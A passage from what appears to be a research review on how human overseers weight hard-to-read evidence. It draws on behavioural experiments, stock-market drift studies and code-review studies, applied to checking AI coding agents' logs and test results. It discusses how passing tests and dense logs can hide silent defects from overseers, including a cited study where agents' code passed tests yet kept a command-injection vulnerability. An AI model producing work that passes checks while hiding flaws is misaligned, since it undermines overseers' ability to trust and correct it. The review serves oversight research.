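Aina and Schneider (2025), in *Weighting Models*, report a similar false certainty. Their participants weighted competing explanations in a biased way and often became more certain whatever the data showed. This violates Bayes' rule, because if every possible result would raise someone's belief in a hypothesis, their belief should have been higher before they saw any result.

The gap between belief and action makes questionnaires harder to use in research on oversight. An overseer might correctly state a 35% chance that an agent's summary is wrong, then approve the work as if the summary were certainly right. Their stated belief would show no underweighting, even though their decision ignored the risk.

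### Truthful reports that are hard to read

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) let participants with an interest in misleading the reader decide how hard the evidence would be to interpret. In the experiments described so far, the researchers made that choice. In each round, one participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully to another, the reader. The sender chose the report's length. A report of length one showed the secret number, while a report of length 20 showed 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. Readers had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for accurate guesses. Senders earned more when readers guessed higher. The 294 participants in the main sessions played 30 rounds, switching roles at random. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the report's length and the guess.

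If readers draw the right conclusion from a long report, senders gain nothing by hiding their number in one. A sender with a 10 reports it plainly. Readers can then rule out a 10 when they see a long report, so a sender with a 9 does better to report plainly too, and the same reasoning continues down to the lowest number.

Senders didn't behave this way. More than half the time they chose reports with at least six numbers. Most senders with a 1 or a 2 chose the maximum length, while most with a 9 or a 10 reported a single number. Senders with low numbers gained by hiding them, because readers guessed too high, by an average of 1.18 when the secret number was 1 and 0.94 when it was 2. For senders with a 2, the expected payoff above the lowest possible payoff was 71% higher than if all readers had drawn the right conclusion.

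Some of this over-guessing involves no bias. When the secret number is 1, a wrong guess can only be too high, so even innocent arithmetic errors raise the average. Jin and colleagues therefore modeled readers who faced long reports, made realistic arithmetic errors and sometimes guessed at random. They compared the model's predictions under different assumptions about what readers believed. The table gives the average guess minus the secret number, for reports with 15 or more numbers.

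| Readers | Secret number 1–3 | Secret number 4–6 | Secret number 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual participants | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model with correct beliefs | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Model with 12.6% naive about senders' motives | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model with overconfidence in arithmetic | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| Model with both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 |

Readers with correct beliefs would have guessed low numbers almost as badly as the participants did, but they would have guessed middle and high numbers better. A reader whose own sum comes to 7 should doubt it, because few senders would hide a 7. Suppose that 5% of long reports conceal a 7, that readers add correctly 73% of the time, and that their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine numbers. A sum of 7 is then right only 56% of the time. A reader who thinks they add correctly 95% of the time would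 estimate that chance at 90%.

The length of the report is an easy, diagnostic cue, but readers gave it too little weight and relied too much on their own reading of the hard part. When Jin and colleagues let the weight on the reader's own sum vary freely in another version of the model, the best fit was a weight of at least 16.8, while the correct weight is 1. So people can overweight difficult evidence once they have made the effort to read it.

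Jin and colleagues changed their explanation of the readers' mistakes across versions of the study. In the first version, they concluded that readers understood why senders used long reports but were overconfident about their ability to assess them. In the October 2018 revision, they again stressed that readers knew senders were hiding bad news. By 2021 they attributed the mistakes to either overconfidence or naivety about the senders' motives, and they kept both possibilities in the article published in 2022.

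The data favour overconfidence over naivety. Participants were asked after the game what number lay behind the longest reports on average. They said 2.5, but the true average was 3.6, so if anything they were too suspicious. Yet when they were looking at such a report, they guessed 4.2 on average. Only 12.6% overestimated the average number behind these reports, whereas 34% of those who took an arithmetic test overestimated their own score. Adding overconfidence to the model improved its fit far more than adding naivety, and adding naivety as well as overconfidence did not improve it further.

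Jin and colleagues also gave 70 participants further sums and told them how often each answer occurred in the long reports. Even with this information, participants guessed too high for the lowest numbers, by 0.95 for a 1 and 0.82 for a 2. The errors in the game itself were larger, at 1.33 and 1.27, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

Other experiments on deliberate complexity give weaker evidence of error. Jin and colleagues cite one by Martin (2015), in which sellers set prices for products whose quality buyers had to work out from strings of arithmetic. The buyers' behaviour was largely consistent with rational inattention. An overseer's problem is similar, although neither game involved AI and a coding agent's log can be long without any intent to obscure. Someone who has worked through 40 dense pages and found nothing alarming may be too sure that they would have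 noticed a flaw.

### Numbers beside words and pictures

Overseers often see one quality of an AI system's work as a number, such as a test pass rate, and another as a description, such as a reviewer's note that the code will be hard to maintain. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, studied such choices in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Each option was better in one respect and worse in another, and the researchers randomly chose which attribute to present as a number. In 20 of the experiments, an attribute influenced choices more when it was presented as a number, and the other experiment tested a possible explanation.

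In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between a better-rated hotel and a cheaper one. One group saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the group with numerical ratings, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% in the group with numerical prices.

Chang and colleagues attribute the shift to the ease of comparing numbers, which lets people see at once which option is better and by how much. The effect shrank when the numbers were harder to process. It was also weaker among people who felt less comfortable with numbers, but it did not vary in this way with actual skill. The researchers also considered whether people take a number as a sign that the attribute is important. In a choice between restaurants, 72.4% called cost the more important attribute when cost was given as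 a number, and 76.4% did so when travel time was. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what that explanation predicts.

Such a shift in preference shows that some people chose inconsistently with their own preferences, provided that the two formats conveyed the same facts. It doesn't measure error directly, because no hotel is correct for everyone. But if each person has one hotel that suits them better, however a website presents the facts, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 18.6 percentage points, the gap between 51.6% and 33.0%. Averaged across the two groups, at least 9.3% of participants then picked the wrong hotel for them. The experiment can't show which group made more errors, or whether people gave the numbers too much weight or the pictures too little.

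Participants didn't always read the pictures and words as having exactly the values the researchers intended, so the two formats may not have conveyed quite the same facts. But these misreadings went in different directions across the experiments, so they are unlikely to explain a consistent shift towards numbers. The effect also appeared in a hiring task with financial incentives and in real donations to charity, so it is not confined to hypothetical choices about holidays.

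The choice of what to quantify affects an overseer's decision. If test results are given as numbers and maintainability is described in words, the overseer may favour the program that does better on the tests, even if they care equally about both and have read everything. Trials of ways to present evidence could test whether showing options side by side helps.

Difficulty can also make people wary of an option itself. In *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025) found that people undervalue options they find complex, in tasks that included belief updating, visual perception and compound risk. Neither risk aversion nor incorrect beliefs could explain this. The effect was larger among people who disliked unknown probabilities and among those who found the task more complex. Someone who is unsure whether they have interpreted a difficult piece of evidence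 correctly might therefore hesitate to act on it, even if they have.

### When difficulty impresses people

There is also evidence that difficulty can increase influence. A reader who can't follow a technical argument may take its presence as a sign that the author is competent. Kimmo Eriksson (2012) tested this in *The nonsense math effect* with 200 online participants who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, varying which one. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and presented an equation that made no sense there.

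Participants in Eriksson's experiment tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly. Eriksson didn't find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, which suggests that the equation impressed mainly those less able to assess it. On this evidence, people may reward what they can't interpret, not just neglect it.

These readers were wrong, by the standard of accuracy, to raise their ratings because of the equation, which had no connection with the research and was, if anything, a reason to lower them. Someone who can't check an equation might still reasonably give it some credit, since mathematics could be a fair sign of careful work in the papers they normally see. The experiment was small, especially for comparisons between fields, and the participants lost nothing by misjudging an abstract. It clearly shows that irrelevant difficulty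 can impress people, but is weak evidence about how much such difficulty would affect a decision with consequences.

In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped civil trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of that expert's credentials. When the testimony was complex, jurors found the expert with stronger credentials more persuasive. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on its content, and the credentials made little difference.

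A juror who followed Bayes' rule would also rely more on an expert's credentials when testimony was hard to assess. Credentials are useful evidence about whether an argument is likely to be sound, but they add little if the juror can fully assess the argument. The experiment had no correct verdict to compare with, so it can't show whether jurors relied on credentials too much.

Cooper and colleagues' result also fits the idea that evidence loses influence when it is hard to interpret, since the content of the testimony mattered less when the testimony was complex. Something similar may have happened in Eriksson's experiment. The readers who raised their ratings had learned nothing from the equation and were responding to its presence, which is visible at a glance, like a credential or a passing test. In both experiments, difficulty seems to have made people rely less on the material's content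 and more on its appearance.

Whether people ignore hard material or admire it then depends largely on what other cues they have and what they take difficulty to mean. An overseer who sees a passing test result may never read the log. Without that result, the overseer may take a long, technical log as a sign of thorough work. Suspicion about the writer's motives should weaken that impression. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, readers knew that senders wanted high guesses, saw the true number after every round, and came to treat long reports as a sign that the number was low. Eriksson's participants had no reason to suspect a trick and got no feedback. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

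The two errors can occur together. The engineer might trust the quiz program more because it came with 40 pages of detailed log, and still give no weight to the warning on page 31. A researcher who measured only the log's overall effect on the engineer's belief could conclude that the engineer had overweighted it. To separate the two errors, the researcher would have to give overseers logs that look equally long and technical but differ in whether they contain the warning.

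## Stock market evidence on neglected information

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what someone should have believed. Stock markets partly solve this problem because prices keep moving after information comes out. If a company's shares keep rising for months after good news that anyone could have read on the first day, investors as a group probably gave the news too little weight at first. The stakes are also much higher than in experiments with coloured balls, and many of the people who set prices read company reports for a living.

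### Measuring neglect with later prices

Suppose an annual report contains news that makes a company's shares worth 10% more. If investors grasp this immediately, the price rises by 10% that day, and the report doesn't help predict later price changes. If the price instead rises by 6% that day and another 4% over the next three months, investors at first gave the news about 60% of its proper weight.

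Share prices move for many reasons besides the news being studied, so researchers work with abnormal returns. An abnormal return is a share's return minus the return one would expect without the news, for instance the return on the whole market over the same days. Drift is an abnormal return that continues in the direction of the news after the first reaction. To measure it, researchers sort thousands of companies into groups by some piece of public information. They then calculate what an investor would have earned by buying shares in one group and selling shares in another short (selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls).

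Drift indicates that prices were slow to reflect information, but it could have several causes. If difficulty of interpretation is one of them, harder information should produce larger or longer-lasting drift. A price also doesn't measure what a typical investor believes, because a few careful readers with enough money can push it to the right level while everyone else ignores the report.

Drift does not always mean that investors have made a mistake. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected everything in company reports, nobody would earn anything by studying them, so some predictability has to remain to reward the effort. Drift is evidence of error when the profit from reading clearly exceeds the cost of reading and trading.

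### Wording and figures in the same announcement

Companies publish their quarterly earnings figures together with a description of how the business is doing, so researchers can compare how quickly prices reflect each. In *Costly Information Processing*, Engelberg (2008) found that the wording of earnings news helped to predict returns even after he accounted for the figures. The wording also had more predictive power at longer horizons, which suggests that prices took longer to reflect it. He used software that analyses grammar to separate statements by subject, and found that statements about good underlying results and about future performance appeared to be the hardest to process.

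Demers and Vega (2008), in *Soft Information in Earnings Announcements*, studied 21,580 announcements by 3,764 companies between 1998 and 2006. They removed the tables, company descriptions and legal disclaimers, then used a program to count words from fixed lists. They measured net optimism as the percentage of words expressing praise, satisfaction or inspiration minus the percentage expressing blame, hardship or denial. Unexpected optimism was associated with higher abnormal returns around the announcement and predicted drift afterwards. Here too, prices took longer to reflect the wording than the figures.

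An earnings figure is easier to interpret than managers' wording, and outsiders can also verify it. Managers choose their own adjectives, so investors have good reason to discount cheerful wording until later results confirm it. But if they discounted it by the right amount, prices would turn out too high about as often as too low, and there would be no drift on average. A better defence of the investors is that Demers and Vega worked out the value of the wording from years of data that nobody had in 1998. People who don't yet know how reliable a signal is may look too cautious in hindsight even if they reason correctly.

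Prices responded more to the wording of announcements when more analysts and journalists followed the company. Demers and Vega attribute this to credibility, since managers who deal with the same analysts every quarter have a reputation to protect. Easier interpretation would produce the same pattern, because analysts and journalists explain announcements to everyone else.

In a 2009 paper, Haifeng You and Xiao-Jun Zhang compared annual reports with one another, rather than comparing words with figures. They found that prices drifted for 12 months after companies filed the reports, and that investors underreacted more to complex reports. This comes closer to testing the effect of difficulty, although companies with complex reports usually have complex businesses as well.

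### Changes from one year's report to the next

US companies reuse much of the text of their annual reports from year to year. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) measured how much companies changed the wording of their annual and quarterly reports between 1995 and 2014. Over the following year, the stocks of companies that had changed little outperformed those of companies that had changed a lot by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month. The gap kept growing for up to 18 months and did not reverse, so the later price movements don't look like an overreaction.

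Cohen and colleagues give the example of Baxter, a medical products company that filed its 2009 report on 23 February 2010. In the previous report, Baxter had said that it might face additional charges related to an infusion pump. In the new one, it warned of substantial additional charges and mentioned recalls 50% more often. The share price hardly moved. About two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles. Cohen and colleagues chose this case knowing how it ended, so the average across all companies is much stronger evidence.

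That average also showed no significant price reaction when companies filed the reports. Most drift follows an initial jump in the same direction, which suggests that investors noticed the news but gave it too little weight. Without a jump, it is more likely that few investors examined the changes. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the regulator's website only 28.4 times immediately after filing, although some investors would have used other services.

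Investors therefore seem to miss changes in the text of company reports largely because they are unaware of them, not because the changes are hard to interpret. A word processor can mark every change between two documents. Financial tables print earlier years' figures beside the latest ones, but the text doesn't show the earlier wording. Baxter's new report contained an easily understood warning about the pump, but nothing in the report indicated that the warning was stronger than the previous one, which is what made it important.

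Compensation for risk is an unlikely explanation for the difference in returns. Investors usually demand higher average returns on riskier shares, but the companies that changed their reports earned lower returns, even though the changes predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies. Analysts also overestimated these companies' earnings, which compensation for risk can't explain. Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff (2018), in *Anomalies and News*, found that predictable abnormal returns are much higher on days with company news. This is consistent with news correcting mistaken beliefs, although news also resolves some risks.

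Selection is a more serious concern, because researchers can sort companies in countless ways and tend to publish the sorts that predict returns. The most striking figure in *Lazy Prices* is a gap of 188 basis points a month, or more than 22% a year, for changes to the section on risk factors. Its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is 2.76, so the data are compatible with a gap of about 55 to 320 basis points. Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued in 2016 that a new predictor should have a t-statistic above 3, given how many others researchers had already tried. The 188-point gap falls below that threshold, while the upper estimate for changes to the whole report (3.59) and a gap of 71 basis points for changes about lawsuits (3.29) exceed it.

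Even the lower estimate of 34 basis points a month seems too large to be just fair compensation for the work of reading the reports. Someone with $10,000 would have made about $400 a year by comparing thousands of reports, so leaving them unread was sensible. That choice is hard to defend for a fund, which could have made about $4 million a year before trading costs by buying $100 million of shares in the unchanged companies and selling short the same amount in the others. Trading costs should have been modest, because the fund would have traded infrequently and sold short mostly large companies whose shares were cheap to borrow.

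### The same news for simple and complicated companies

In *Complicated Firms* (2012), Lauren Cohen and Dong Lou came closer to isolating the effect of how hard information is to interpret. They compared companies in a single industry with conglomerates, which operate in several. Suppose good news about oil raises the value of oil businesses by 10%. An investor can apply that figure directly to a pure oil company. For a conglomerate with 40% of its value in oil and 60% in an unaffected industry, the investor has to multiply 10% by 40% to get a rise of 4%.

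Cohen and Lou found that returns on single-industry companies predicted later returns on conglomerates in the same industries. An investor who traded on this pattern would have earned 118 basis points a month. The pattern was stronger for more complicated conglomerates, as we would expect if the extra calculation they require caused the delay. Professional analysts also revised their forecasts for single-industry companies before their forecasts for conglomerates.

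Most of the changes in *Lazy Prices* were bad news, and difficulties with short selling can delay the effect of bad news on prices. Those difficulties can't explain neglect of good news, which David Hirshleifer, Po-Hsuan Hsu and Dongmei Li reported in 2018. They measured the originality of a company's patents by the range of technologies the patents drew on. Companies with more original patents later had higher profits and abnormal returns, especially if they were hard to value or received little attention from investors. The researchers suggest that investors may distrust complexity as well as overlook it. Participants in the experiments by de Clippel and colleagues similarly undervalued complex options.

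### Decay after publication

These patterns may not last. In a 2016 paper, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 published predictors of stock returns. The returns were 26% lower after the original researchers' data ended and 58% lower after publication. If *Lazy Prices* followed the average, its 34–58 basis points would fall to 14–24 after publication.

The timing of a pattern's decay helps to explain what caused it. If the original result was a statistical accident, the pattern should disappear right after the study's sample period, whether or not anyone publishes the result. If the pattern was compensation for a risk that investors already understood, publication should make little difference. A further fall after publication suggests that investors learned about a mistake and began to correct it.

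Software has also made reading easier. Charles Martineau reported in 2022 that large companies' shares had not drifted after earnings surprises since 2006. Earnings surprises are numbers, which programs can read easily. The data in *Lazy Prices* end in 2014, long before language models could quickly compare thousands of filings, so investors may now miss far fewer of the changes between filings. If they do, this would support the view that the effort of reading delayed price reactions, but it would also make recent prices a poor guide to how people read unaided.

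By the measure Cohen and colleagues used in *Lazy Prices*, annual reports grew to about six times their 1995 length over roughly two decades, and companies made about 12 times as many changes from one year to the next. Earlier researchers had noticed that stock prices reacted less and less to such changes when the reports were filed, and concluded that the reports had become less informative. *Lazy Prices* contradicts that conclusion, because the changes still predicted what would happen to the companies. The weaker reaction is consistent with the reports taking more effort to read, though much else about markets changed over the same years.

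### Beating a forecast, and by how much

The studies so far do not show whether investors read the neglected information at all. In *Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2025) examined a case in which an easy cue and a figure that is harder to interpret often appear together. Earnings news usually says whether a company beat or missed the average of analysts' forecasts, which anyone can understand. It is much harder to work out how differently the share price should react to earnings of $2.03 a share than to earnings of $1.98.

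In their model, investors use the cue to form a first impression, then adjust it with their own rough estimate of what the exact figure implies:

response = λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × average response for the category

λ gets smaller as the figure gets harder to interpret. This resembles the model by Gabaix and Graeber described earlier, except that the default depends on the easy cue. Suppose a small beat warrants a price rise of 1%, a large beat 7% and the average beat 4%. If λ is 0.8, investors respond on average with a rise of 1.6% to the small beat and 6.4% to the large one. If λ is 0.5, the rises are 2.5% and 5.5%. Greater difficulty thus makes investors overreact more to small surprises and underreact more to large ones.

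Graeber and colleagues tested this on more than 176,000 earnings announcements by over 6,000 US companies between 1986 and 2019. They expressed each earnings surprise as a share of the stock price, so earnings $1 above the forecast on a $100 share count as a surprise of 1%. They measured abnormal returns over five trading days. Companies that beat the forecast by 1% had returns 8.56 percentage points higher, on average, than companies that missed it by 1%. Beating the forecast by 2% instead of 1% added only 0.30 percentage points.

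That pattern alone doesn't show that investors neglect the size of a surprise. Small surprises may be more informative about lasting profits than large ones. Managers also sometimes nudge earnings just above the forecast, so a narrow miss can be a sign of larger problems. Graeber and colleagues therefore compared companies by valuation uncertainty, the spread of values one gets by applying the pricing ratios of different industry peers to the same company. When the spread is wide, the same earnings could justify very different share prices.

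For surprises within 0.2% of the share price, which make up more than half the sample, the price response depended mainly on whether a company had beaten the forecast. Each 0.1% of surprise moved the price by 1.71% at average valuation uncertainty and by 1.94% at one standard deviation above average, a 13% stronger response. For all surprises within 5% of the share price, the size of the surprise mattered more to the estimate, and each 1% of surprise moved the price by 2.4% at average uncertainty and by 2.1% at the higher level, about 13% less. The model predicts both the stronger response to small surprises and the weaker response over the wider range.

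The stronger response to surprises near zero is a more robust result than the weaker response to large ones. The weaker response was no longer statistically significant when Graeber and colleagues estimated the response to large surprises separately, instead of fitting one line through small and large surprises. It was also absent under two other definitions of surprise, one in dollars and one relative to the spread of analysts' forecasts. Results were mixed for other signs that a company is hard to value. The table shows how much stronger or weaker the price response was for harder-to-value companies. The signs have different scales, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

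| Sign that a company is hard to value | Surprises within 0.2% of share price | Surprises within 5% of share price |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation uncertainty | +13% | −13% |
| Cash flows further in the future | +8% | −5% |
| No dominant line of business | +20% | +23% |
| Volatile share price | +16% | −4% (not significant) |
| Heavy trading | +23% | +11% |

The third row uses a measure from *Complicated Firms*. Prices of companies without a dominant line of business responded more strongly to surprises in both ranges, and the relative difference didn't shrink as the range widened. Market data therefore give more support to the claim that difficulty makes investors rely more on an easy cue than to the claim that it makes them neglect the harder figure.

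Graeber and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the stronger response. Companies with high valuation uncertainty did not have more persistent small surprises, and they were no more likely to narrowly beat the forecast. The results also held when the researchers excluded announcements that came with new management guidance. Uncertainty in general can't explain the stronger response either, because the response near zero was almost 10% weaker when analysts disagreed more. Disagreement among analysts makes it less clear what counts as beating the forecast, so the cue is harder to read.

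Investors' experience with similar news also appears to matter. Prices responded more to the size of a surprise in ranges where surprises had been common. The frequency of past surprises accounted for about half the jump in returns between companies that missed the forecast and companies that beat it. If familiarity makes evidence easier to interpret, a rare warning could be the most important evidence and also the hardest to weigh correctly.

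A stronger reaction is a mistake only if prices later reverse, and a weaker one only if they keep moving in the same direction. Graeber and colleagues looked for both patterns over the following weeks. Their estimates were mostly in the predicted directions but too imprecise to be conclusive. The market data therefore show that investors respond differently when companies are hard to value, but not that either response was wrong.

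### Irrelevant text and a time limit

Because hard-to-value companies differ from others in many ways, Graeber and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the difficulty without changing the news. In December 2024 they recruited 1,000 US investors with trading accounts and kept 897 for the main analysis. Each participant read hypothetical news about five real companies that were due to report within days, then predicted how much each company's share price would change on the day it reported. In one version, Darden Restaurants had earned $1.94 a share against a forecast of $2.02, and its shares had been trading at $164.73.

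The researchers randomly varied the size of the beat or miss. Half the participants saw only the news. The others also saw irrelevant company history, such as who had founded the business, and had to answer within 40 seconds to stay eligible for a bonus. The limit was fairly lenient, since the median answer without it took 25 seconds, and participants exceeded it in only 6.7% of rounds.

The added difficulty made predictions 50% more sensitive to the smallest surprises, but 20% less sensitive across the full range. Both groups had the same relevant facts, so differences between companies can't explain these results. The weaker response to the size of the surprise was clear here, though it was fragile in the market data.

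Participants in the experiment faced the extra text and the time limit together, so either could have caused the change. Some may have skipped the figures, while others may have read them but used them imprecisely. The researchers also did not establish which group's predictions were more accurate. The incentive was weak in practice, because only one participant in ten could win the $50 bonus, and only if the company's real surprise was within 10% of the invented one. On average, participants put the chance of such a match at 57%. This seems far too high for surprises chosen at random, but it suggests that they took the task seriously.

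### When the figures arrive ready to read

Investors may disregard information even when they don't have to search for it. In *Why Do Individual Investors Disregard Accounting Information?*, Blankespoor, deHaan and colleagues (2019) studied automated news articles that gave individual investors a company's latest earnings news along with its past stock returns. They found no evidence that these investors' trades reflected the earnings news, although the investors did respond to the past returns in the same articles.

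The articles made the information easier to notice and acquire, but readers still had to integrate it into their view of what the share was worth. A past return is easier to use because a reader can assume that a rising share will keep rising. Someone who reads that earnings grew by 8% still has to work out what other investors expected and how much of the news the price already reflects.

The response to past returns suggests that these investors were using the easier of two facts, rather than sensibly declining to compete with professionals. An individual had little to gain from trading on the earnings news if professionals had already done so, but the same applies to past returns, which professionals knew at least as well. Some individuals may still have used the earnings news, despite the lack of evidence that they did.

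Placement and timing can affect how investors respond to information even when it is easy to understand. Companies can slow the spread of bad news by putting it in a footnote, which gets less attention than the main text, according to UCLA Anderson Review's overview of research on limited attention. Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet found in 2009 that the immediate price response to earnings was 15% weaker for Friday announcements than for those on other days. Earnings are no harder to interpret on a Friday, so distraction is the more likely cause. A slow price response therefore can't show that investors underweight information because it is hard to interpret unless researchers hold placement and timing constant.

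### Overseers have no market price to rely on

An investor who reads nothing can still trade at a roughly right price, because it takes only some attentive investors with money to correct it. An engineer who accepts an AI agent's work without reading the log has no such protection, because the log may have no other reader. Since careful investors can hide other people's neglect, the size of a price drift can't be used to estimate how much weight an individual overseer gives to a log.

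Fischer, Heinle and colleagues propose that investors use past prices and other public information to decide which companies to study closely, and they report supporting evidence from records of what investors looked up. In their model, investors search for more information after a large price movement that nobody can explain. An overseer has no comparable reason to open the log when a defect is silent, meaning that the visible tests don't reveal it.

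Investors also find out fairly soon how a company has performed, while an overseer has no later share price to reveal a mistake. Baxter's shareholders, for example, learned what the revised warning meant within about two months.

The stock market studies suggest what to look for in tests of overseers. A summary may report that an agent's program passed a performance threshold and also give the exact score. If overseers behave like the investors in the experiment, time pressure and irrelevant detail will make them rely more on the pass and less on the score. An agent's latest log may contain a warning that looks routine until someone compares it with the previous log. If the tool doesn't show the two logs side by side, even an overseer who understands every line could miss the change.

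## Code review studies

Reviewers' mistakes are easier to trace in code than in share prices. Researchers can plant a defect in a program, so they know the right verdict, and they can choose tests that the defective program passes. Good and bad programs then produce the same test results, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by working out what the code does. Researchers can also record which tests a reviewer runs, how long the review takes and what the reviewer concludes.

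Code that passes its tests but fails at its purpose also occurs when no one has planted it. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks. Among 1,030 valid runs, they confirmed 170 in which the code passed the available tests but contained a vulnerability. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that turned users' input into system commands, which lets attackers run their own commands. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous step. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the share of failures is a poor guide to current agents.

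### Reviewers of human-written code

Software teams usually have a second programmer read each change before it joins the shared code. On platforms such as GitHub, the change arrives as a pull request, which lists the altered files in alphabetical order. A file's place in that list is unrelated to how hard the file is to understand, so if place affects what reviewers find, the likely cause is how much attention they give each file.

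In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One defect wrongly denied a 10% discount to customers at membership level 2. When its file came first, 61% of participants found the defect, compared with 36% when its file came last. The other defect doubled the shipping charge for British customers. When its file came first, 52% found it, compared with 43% when its file came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

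Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. After the researchers revealed the defects, 73% of participants said that the file's position had made no difference to whether they found the discount error, so people can evidently neglect part of a review without noticing.

Records of real projects show the same decline in attention, though its consequences are harder to establish. Fregnan and colleagues found that later files in 219,476 pull requests received fewer comments, even after allowing for how much of each file had changed. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that, across 330,343 pull requests, each extra file lowered the odds of a given file receiving a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would lower them by about 60%.

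But Rahman and colleagues found only a weak link between a file's position and later bugs. Among files that programmers later changed again, the next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of those in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. This is a crude measure of what reviewers missed, since it implies that more than half of these files had a hidden bug. Files that later needed a fix also had slightly more comments than the others, perhaps because complicated code invites both comments and bugs. The number of comments is therefore easy for managers to check but doesn't show that a review was careful.

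These studies concern evidence that reviewers barely looked at. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, comes closer to examining evidence that is hard to interpret. In this study, 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small code change and two larger ones containing planted defects. Some defects were "delocalized", meaning that a reviewer had to combine knowledge of several parts of the code to find them. Developers with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, were moderately better at finding the delocalized defects. Working memory made almost no difference for other defects.

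One would expect that pattern if connecting lines of code takes effort beyond reading them. A reviewer can read every relevant line and still fail to see how they fit together. Reviewers also found a larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones. Baum and colleagues could not establish whether the order of the code mattered, and their sample was smaller than they had planned.

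Reviewers' expectations also affect what they find. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, told 150 developers to assume that the code they were reviewing compiled and passed all its tests. The code had two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. Asking developers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, and adding a checklist brought no significant further gain.

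All the developers in that experiment reviewed the same code. A single instruction to look for security problems had a large effect, which suggests that many who missed the vulnerabilities could have recognised them but weren't looking for that kind of problem. Part of the effect may have arisen because developers reasonably took the instruction as a sign that the code had security problems.

### Programmers overseeing a coding agent

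The fullest account of how people miss an AI system's silent defects comes from an October 2026 experiment. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent to do them with. For each task, the researchers determined what kind of code the agent would first deliver:

- In two tasks, the code was correct and passed a set of automatic checks.
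- In two, it had a silent defect. It broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input, but still passed the checks.
- In two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. The code had to pass a set of checks before they could submit their work, but they couldn't see what the checks tested. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

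A pass was even less informative than the warning implied. The correct code and the silently defective code both passed every time, and each participant was due to receive two of each. Someone who knew those proportions and had seen only a pass on the agent's first attempt should have put the chance of a defect at 50%. Participants didn't know the proportions, but they had the warning.

The researchers obtained usable results for 71 silent-defect cases. In 65 of them, participants went beyond the required checks. In 40, they examined a risk that arose from the task's own requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, at least one by reading the code directly, for a total of 28 of the 71 (39%).

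The billing task shows why so much checking achieved so little. The program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds. Here is what three possible tests would show, with invented amounts:

| Test | Correct program | Agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
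| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The first two tests give the same result with or without the defect, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Running ten more like them might feel thorough but would add no evidence about the defect. The second is a reasonable test of a real requirement, but only the third exposes the defect. Anyone who runs the third can see within seconds that a fully refunded member shouldn't owe $50, so the hard part is thinking to test refunds.

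The same distinction explains most of the 43 misses:

| How far the participant got | Missed defects | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | No diagnostic evidence |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No diagnostic evidence |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 | No diagnostic evidence |
| Exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | Misread or underweighted the evidence |
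| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Failed at the repair |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced a result that could have revealed the defect. Participants produced such a result in 35 cases. Misreading or underweighting can account for only five of these, and the records don't show which of the two it was. The experiment is much better evidence that people fail to seek diagnostic evidence than that they underweight it.

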